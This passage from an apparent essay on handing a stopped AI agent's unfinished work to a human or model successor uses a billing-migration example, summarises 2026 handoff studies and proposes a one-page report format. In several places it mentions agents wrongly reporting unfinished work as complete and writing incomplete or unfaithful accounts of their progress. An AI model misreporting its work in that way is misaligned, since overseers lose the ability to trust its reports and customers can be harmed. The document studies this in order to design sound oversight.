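The harness should fill in this part of the report by running read-only queries as soon as the agent stops. This works even if the model is unavailable or somebody has stopped the agent for misbehaving. If the harness itself has crashed, the report can give only the last reading in the log, with the time it was taken and the words "not checked since".

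Here is the current-state part of our agent's report, as the harness would write it at 16:40:

| Statement | True as of | Source | Check again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The billing job is paused | 16:40 | Query of the scheduler | Yes, before restarting it or relying on the pause |
| The pause is there to prevent double charges | 09:02 | Agent's stated purpose, saved in the log | No, though nothing else confirms it |
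| 120 customers have a new subscription and no old one | 09:10 to 16:36, depending on the customer | Receipts from both billing systems | Yes, before charging or changing any of them |
| Number 121 has a new subscription | 16:37 | Receipt from the new billing system | Yes, before the billing job runs |
| Number 121's old subscription may or may not be active | 16:38 | Log entry with no reply | Yes, before the billing job runs |
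| 115 customers have had the email | 16:36 | Receipts from the email service | No |
| Nobody has asked legal about 134, 158 and 190 | 16:40 | Agent's account, and no request in the log | Yes, because a colleague may have asked |

The harness can run the same queries again when the successor opens the report. It should show the new readings beside the old ones, so she can tell from any difference that somebody else has made changes.

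### The billing job at 01:30

Suppose nobody acts on the report until 01:30, half an hour before the job is due. The report's first line lists the job as paused. If the successor believes this, she may leave number 121 until morning, thinking the worst outcome is a late billing run. Or she may settle number 121 and then try to restart the job. If the scheduler uses one button to switch between "paused" and "active", she could turn the job off while thinking she had turned it on.

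She queries the scheduler instead and finds the job active, with its next run at 02:00. The job's history shows that a colleague in finance switched it back on at 18:00, so the report, which was correct when the harness wrote it, has been wrong for seven and a half hours.

The scheduler doesn't show why he did it. He may have left number 121 out of tonight's run, as the report's fallback allows, which would make the job safe, but she finds no exclusion in its settings. He doesn't answer his phone, so she pauses the job again. The pause is quick to undo, and it prevents any charges while she investigates.

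Number 121 has two active subscriptions. She confirms that finance still approves the migration, cancels the old subscription and queries the old system again to check that the cancellation worked. Then she searches both systems for customers who are active in both and finds none. This search also covers the other 120, whose receipts are up to 16 hours old, and would have exposed any move that the agent had wrongly logged as complete.

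| | Report at 16:40 | Her check at 01:30 | After her work, at 01:45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing job | Paused | Active, next run at 02:00 | Active, next run at 02:00 |
| Number 121's old subscription | Unknown | Active | Cancelled |
| Customers active in both systems | Not checked | Number 121 | None |

The job's status is the same at 01:45 as at 01:30, so someone comparing only those two readings might conclude that she had done nothing to it. She therefore logs the pause and the restart separately, each with its time and her reason, and leaves a note for the colleague in finance, who doesn't yet know that his change nearly charged a customer twice.

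## How the form and length of a report affect whoever resumes the work

Our successor had half an hour when she opened the report at 01:30. The harness could have given her anything from a login for the billing systems to the agent's whole transcript. Two experiments from 2026 compared options like these. In both, one AI model took over unfinished programming work from another, and no human read the reports.

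### Handoff Debt

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measures how much extra work a successor does when a handoff leaves out information it needs. The study used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with hidden tests that check each repair. An agent running on Qwen, a small open-weight model, started each task. The researchers interrupted these runs 181 times in total, after the first edit to the code, after the first test result and, in the 31 runs that got that far, after the first edit following a failed test.

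Each successor got the original task and the files as the agent had left them, plus one of the following:

- nothing else
- the full history of the agent's commands, edits and results
- a free summary, which Qwen wrote in prose from the history
- structured notes with fixed fields, where software filled in facts such as the latest test result, and Qwen added the rest, including what was still uncertain and what to do next

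The successors were Qwen itself and two other small models, Gemma and Devstral. All three had instructions to check any history or notes before relying on them. In the table, a step is one action or one result, so 99 steps is roughly 50 actions. Prompt tokens are the pieces of text the model read, added up over the whole run.

| Successor | What it got besides the files | Median steps | Median prompt tokens | Tasks solved |
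|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Nothing | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| | Full history | 41 | 811,000 | 52.5% |
| | Free summary | 53 | 602,000 | 51.4% |
| | Structured notes | 55 | 660,000 | 50.8% |
| Gemma | Nothing | 49 | 738,000 | 42.5% |
| | Full history | 21 | 300,000 | 49.2% |
| | Free summary | 33 | 319,000 | 44.2% |
| | Structured notes | 39 | 317,000 | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Nothing | 175 | 3.94 million | 34.3% |
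| | Full history | 73 | 1.66 million | 49.2% |
| | Free summary | 123 | 2.30 million | 43.6% |
| | Structured notes | 125 | 2.30 million | 44.8% |

Any account of the earlier work cut the median number of steps by between 20% and 59%. The full history saved the most steps for all three models. A successor with only the files had to reread code and rerun tests to learn what the first agent had already found. The savings were about the same when the researchers repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each. The full history also saved steps when Gemma or Devstral started the work.

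The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less consistent. The full history raised the solved rate by 6.1 points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral, all statistically significant. The summary and the structured notes reliably raised it only for Devstral, which solved the fewest tasks without help.

### Unfinished work and failed tests

At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the first agent had already fixed the fault, and the successor only had to avoid spoiling the repair. At another 10, the agent had broken something that used to work. The remaining 110 are closest to the billing migration, because there was still work to finish:

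| Successor | Files only | Full history | Free summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23.6% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemma | 17.3% | 23.6% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Devstral | 13.6% | 24.5% | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Even with the best account, successors finished fewer than three in ten of these tasks. Gemma did worse with either kind of notes than with none, but only by one or two tasks.

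Devstral's results show why it helps to separate the two kinds of work. It solved a net 17 more tasks with the free summary than with the files alone. In 13 of those, the repair was already right and Devstral left it alone, and only 3 were unfinished tasks that it completed. In this case, the summary did much more to prevent damage than to help finish the job. Preventing damage still matters in the billing migration, where a successor who redoes finished work could email customers twice.

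Successors needed the most steps when the agent was interrupted after a failed test. With only the files, Qwen needed a median of 122 steps at that point, compared with 101 after a first edit and 93 after a first test result. Gemma needed 63 and Devstral 191, which were also more than they needed at the other points. After a failed test, the files contain an attempted fix but no description of the problem, so the successor has to find out which test the agent ran, how it failed and what the latest edit was meant to achieve.

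The full history raised the solve rate at these points from 35.5% to 48.4% for Qwen and from 19.4% to 38.7% for Devstral. There were only 31 such points, so the gains amount to four more solved tasks for Qwen and six for Devstral. These tasks were probably also harder, since the first agent had already failed at them.

Similarly, someone who looks only at the billing systems may find that customer 121 has two active subscriptions, but won't find the cancellation request that timed out at 16:38.

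### The Handoff Tax

Users of coding agents sometimes switch models partway through a task, either to a stronger one because the cheap one is struggling or to a cheaper one because the hard part seems done. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They set seven switch points based on the lengths of the starting model's own runs on tasks of similar difficulty. At the earliest point, 5% of those runs had finished, and at the latest, half had. The edited files stayed in place at every switch.

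The successor also got the full history, a summary by the first model, a summary it wrote after reading the history, or only a note that another agent had worked on the task. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| What the successor got besides the files | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
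|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the successor | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| No history | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| *No handoff, weaker model throughout* | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
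| *No handoff, stronger model throughout* | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |

The last two rows differ between directions because each comparison covers only tasks that the first model hadn't finished by the switch.

A stronger successor did worst with the full history and best with none. Ganz and colleagues express this as the share of the gap between the two models that the handoff recovers:

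share recovered = (rate after handoff − weaker model's rate) ÷ (stronger model's rate − weaker model's rate)

For GPT with no history, that is (79.7 − 58.7) ÷ (83.7 − 58.7), or 84%. With the full history, it is a little over a third. A weaker successor, by contrast, did worst with no history, 4.7 points lower than with the full history for Claude and 5.6 points lower for GPT.

Each step Opus took with the full history also cost 2.2 times as much as one with Haiku's summary. Discarding Haiku's work, including its edits, and letting Opus start again would have been cheaper than passing on the full history. It would have cost $0.90 per task and solved 79.2% of tasks. Restarting is not an option in the billing migration, because a company can't throw away 120 customer moves.

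### Whether the two experiments agree

The two studies agree about successors that are no stronger than the model they replace. In the main test in *Handoff Debt*, none of the three successors was clearly stronger, and the full history helped all of them. It helped Gemma about as much as Qwen, and Devstral considerably more, so a change of model doesn't in itself make the full history harmful. The relative strength of the two models seems to matter more. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may get stuck on a weaker one's mistakes. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it directly.

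The two studies also gave the successor different instructions. KC and Budathoki labelled the history as another agent's and told the successor to check it. Ganz and colleagues normally passed it on without mentioning the change of model. When they added a notice of the change for Opus, its solved rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. But the notice didn't tell Opus to check the history, which might have helped more.

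### The case for full histories and the case for notes

People writing notes can't be sure which details the successor will need. In one of KC and Budathoki's tasks, only the successor with the full history solved the problem. In another, the structured notes were unclear about whether the tests had passed. The successor with those notes failed, while those with the full history or the free summary succeeded.

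A full history is most valuable when it contains facts that exist nowhere else. In the synthetic tasks described earlier, Li and colleagues made successors rely on choices and completed actions from previous conversations. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the full history, 52.1% with a structured record and 42.8% with a prose summary. All six models they tested did better with the full history than with the structured record.

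Ganz and colleagues found something similar outside programming. When users revealed their requirements one message at a time, switching to the stronger Claude model with the full history recovered 86% of the gap. In web research, the same kind of switch between GPT models recovered almost 96%. They tested only the full history in these settings, so notes might have worked equally well. The head of finance's spoken instruction to keep every renewal date is like the requirements those users revealed, because neither billing system records it.

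The first argument for notes is that they are shorter than the full history. In KC and Budathoki's study, successors started with a median of 87,000 characters when given the full history and about 10,000 when given notes. The task itself took up 7,200 of those characters. A history also grows with the job, and the billing agent worked for more than seven hours. Much of a history is dead ends, and KC and Budathoki saw successors spend effort separating those from useful evidence.

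Adding the history to good notes can also make agents perform worse. In *ContinuityBench*, agents resumed interrupted tasks with a structured summary, either alone or with the full action history. The summary alone did better in 11 of 18 settings, only slightly more than half. In *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents returned to their own unfinished work after doing other tasks. Selecting the relevant history and adding short summaries of the task's state raised completion by 5.5 to 15.5 points. Filtering had an obvious advantage here because the unfiltered history was full of requests about the other tasks.

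Structured notes work somewhat better than free prose, though not in every test. KC and Budathoki found no consistent difference. In Li and colleagues' tests, a length limit cut off the ends of some prose summaries, and the structured records sometimes drew on extra information. On the 429 tasks without either problem, the structured records still scored 3 points higher on average.

None of these experiments tested the obvious compromise, which is short structured notes with links to the full history so that the successor can look up what the notes omit. *ContinuityBench* comes closest, but it gave the model the notes and the history together, whereas a person given a link might not open the history.

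### What may change when the reader is human

Excluding the task description, KC and Budathoki's typical history was about 80,000 characters long, or about 13,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need almost an hour to read it, and longer if much of it was command output. The typical notes would take about two minutes. At 01:30, our successor did not have time to finish the history before the billing job ran. The full history reduced the number of steps, but that advantage may disappear for people because the step count excludes reading time.

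A human successor can also ask questions, and might get an answer in seconds from a colleague or the reloaded model. The models in these experiments could not question the agent they replaced, so they had to investigate anything the notes left out. Short notes are therefore safer for a human than for those models, provided the human notices what is missing.

The advice to give a stronger successor no history is the least likely to carry over. It worked in programming because the files held the agent's edits and the successor could run tests. Neither billing system shows the legal blocker, and a mistake in either one charges a real customer. It is also hard to say whether a person counts as the stronger or weaker successor, because she may understand the company far better than the agent did but know nothing about the agent's last 400 tool calls.

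A human who takes over may well share AI models' tendency to accept inherited work. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five models files that an earlier agent had wrongly submitted as complete. The models got the original request but no sign that anything was wrong. On one set of programming tasks, their success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 points lower than when they started from scratch. In most of the failed runs, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. *SWE-Residual* cites earlier work that found a similar anchoring effect in human developers who reuse existing material. A tidy list of 120 successful moves could have the same effect on our successor, so the report has to state plainly what is unfinished.

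### Studies of people and agents' work

No published study appears to have examined people resuming a stopped agent's work or compared different reports for that purpose, but several studies are closely related.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) is an observational study of developers who worked alongside an agent on 33 software issues. They edited its code, asked it to explain its changes and sometimes stopped it early. They dropped 4 issues for outside reasons and were satisfied with the final result on 16 of the other 29. These developers could watch the agent as it worked, so they had less to reconstruct than somebody on call would. Agents have also improved a great deal since then.

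Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed agents' code changes after open-source projects had accepted them. Of 263 later fixes, 27.4% came from people and 69.6% from the same agent. People do fix agents' work, but everyone had considered this work finished, and the data don't show what the people needed to know.

Other researchers have timed people looking up facts about an agent's run. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants took an average of 44.0 seconds to answer a question with a visual display of the run and 99.7 seconds with the software's ordinary logs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people using a redesigned interface were 74 seconds faster at answering questions about what the agent had produced. The way a record looks affects how quickly people find things in it, but neither test asked participants to continue the work, so we don't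 know whether they would have made fewer mistakes in doing so.

Even a short run can leave a lot to read. *Atlas* (2026) had 14 people review research that agents had done in an average of 84 minutes. Each run left about 170 separate items, along with 22 options the agent had put off.

### A one-page report for the billing migration

Suppose the agent stopped because it reached its step limit, and the five customers it moved but didn't email are numbers 37, 64, 88, 102 and 118. The report could read as follows, with each entry in the last column linking to the record it names.

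**Billing migration, stopped Monday 16:40 at the step limit. Safe to leave until 02:00 Tuesday. The migration lead is responsible until somebody accepts.**

| Part | What the successor reads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Restart the nightly billing job before 02:00. The agent paused it to prevent double charges. | Log entry for the pause, 09:02 |
| Blocker | Do not restart the job until number 121 has exactly one active subscription. You can settle this yourself. Only the head of finance can waive it. Fallback: leave 121 out of tonight's run. | Change request 88 |
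| Blocker | Do not move or email 134, 158 or 190, or cancel their old subscriptions, until the head of legal approves each in writing. Nobody has asked yet. Fallback: carry on with the other 76. | Original request |
| Unknown outcome | The old subscription for 121 (S-4417) may still be active. The cancellation timed out at 16:38. Check after 16:50. If it is active, cancel it to finish the move, or cancel the new one to undo it. | MIG-121-CANCEL |
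| Still owed | Charge 115 customers their old price for 12 months unless they change plan (head of finance). Email 37, 64, 88, 102 and 118, then 121 once settled. Ask legal about the three. Move and email the other 76. Keep every renewal date. | Original request, email template, instruction from head of finance |
| Done, can be undone | 120 customers moved. To undo one, reinstate the old subscription, check it, then cancel the new one and refund any charge. The first deadline is 09:10 next Monday. Needs approval from the head of finance. | Receipts, old terms for each customer |
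| Done, cannot be undone | 115 emails sent. A correction can follow, with approval from the head of customer service. | Email receipts |
| Current state | Billing job paused at 16:40. Not checked: customers active in both systems, and other systems that link to the old subscriptions. | Live queries, rerun on opening |
| Everything else | Search the log and transcript, or ask the agent, which can no longer change anything. | Full history |

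The deadline and blockers come first because they can make an ordinary action harmful. When Sun and colleagues restored every field of a blocker except the stop status, the successor recognised the blocker in only 40.6% of runs, which supports stating the prohibition outright. Their experiment didn't vary where the blocker appeared, so putting it at the top rests on common sense.

Number 121 comes next because failed attempts were the hardest thing for KC and Budathoki's successors to reconstruct. The open obligations come before the completed moves so that the reader learns what is missing before she sees how much went well. This order follows from the results of *SWE-Residual*, but nobody has tested whether a report's order reduces the tendency to accept inherited work. The report includes the instruction about renewal dates because it is what Deng and colleagues call an accepted choice.

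The harness should fill in the completed actions and the current state, because an agent left to write freely would probably describe the blocker well but leave gaps in its account of its progress and checks. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), coding agents that couldn't continue wrote tickets asking a human for help. According to a model that graded the tickets, they almost always named the blocker, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had checked.

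Putting the current state near the end is the most doubtful choice. Most readers don't need it at first, because the deadline and blockers already contain the urgent parts. But if a colleague restarted the job at 18:00, the page would open with a line that is no longer true. The harness should therefore move any reading that has changed since 16:40 to the top, though this is also untested.

The evidence column follows *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), which recommends that a claim of completed work name the record that supports it, the conditions under which the agent checked it and what remains unverified. The links also keep the page short while giving the successor access to the history. It is unclear whether people on call would follow the links at 01:30, but a company could find out by watching a few of them try.

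One page is also a guess. It is close to the length of KC and Budathoki's notes, which suited models. Bishop and colleagues' reports based only on the log contained less information but almost no false statements. Hospitals' fixed forms worked alongside training, but someone called in for the first time won't have had any. That person might need an extra line explaining what the billing job does, while a colleague from finance could manage with the first four rows.
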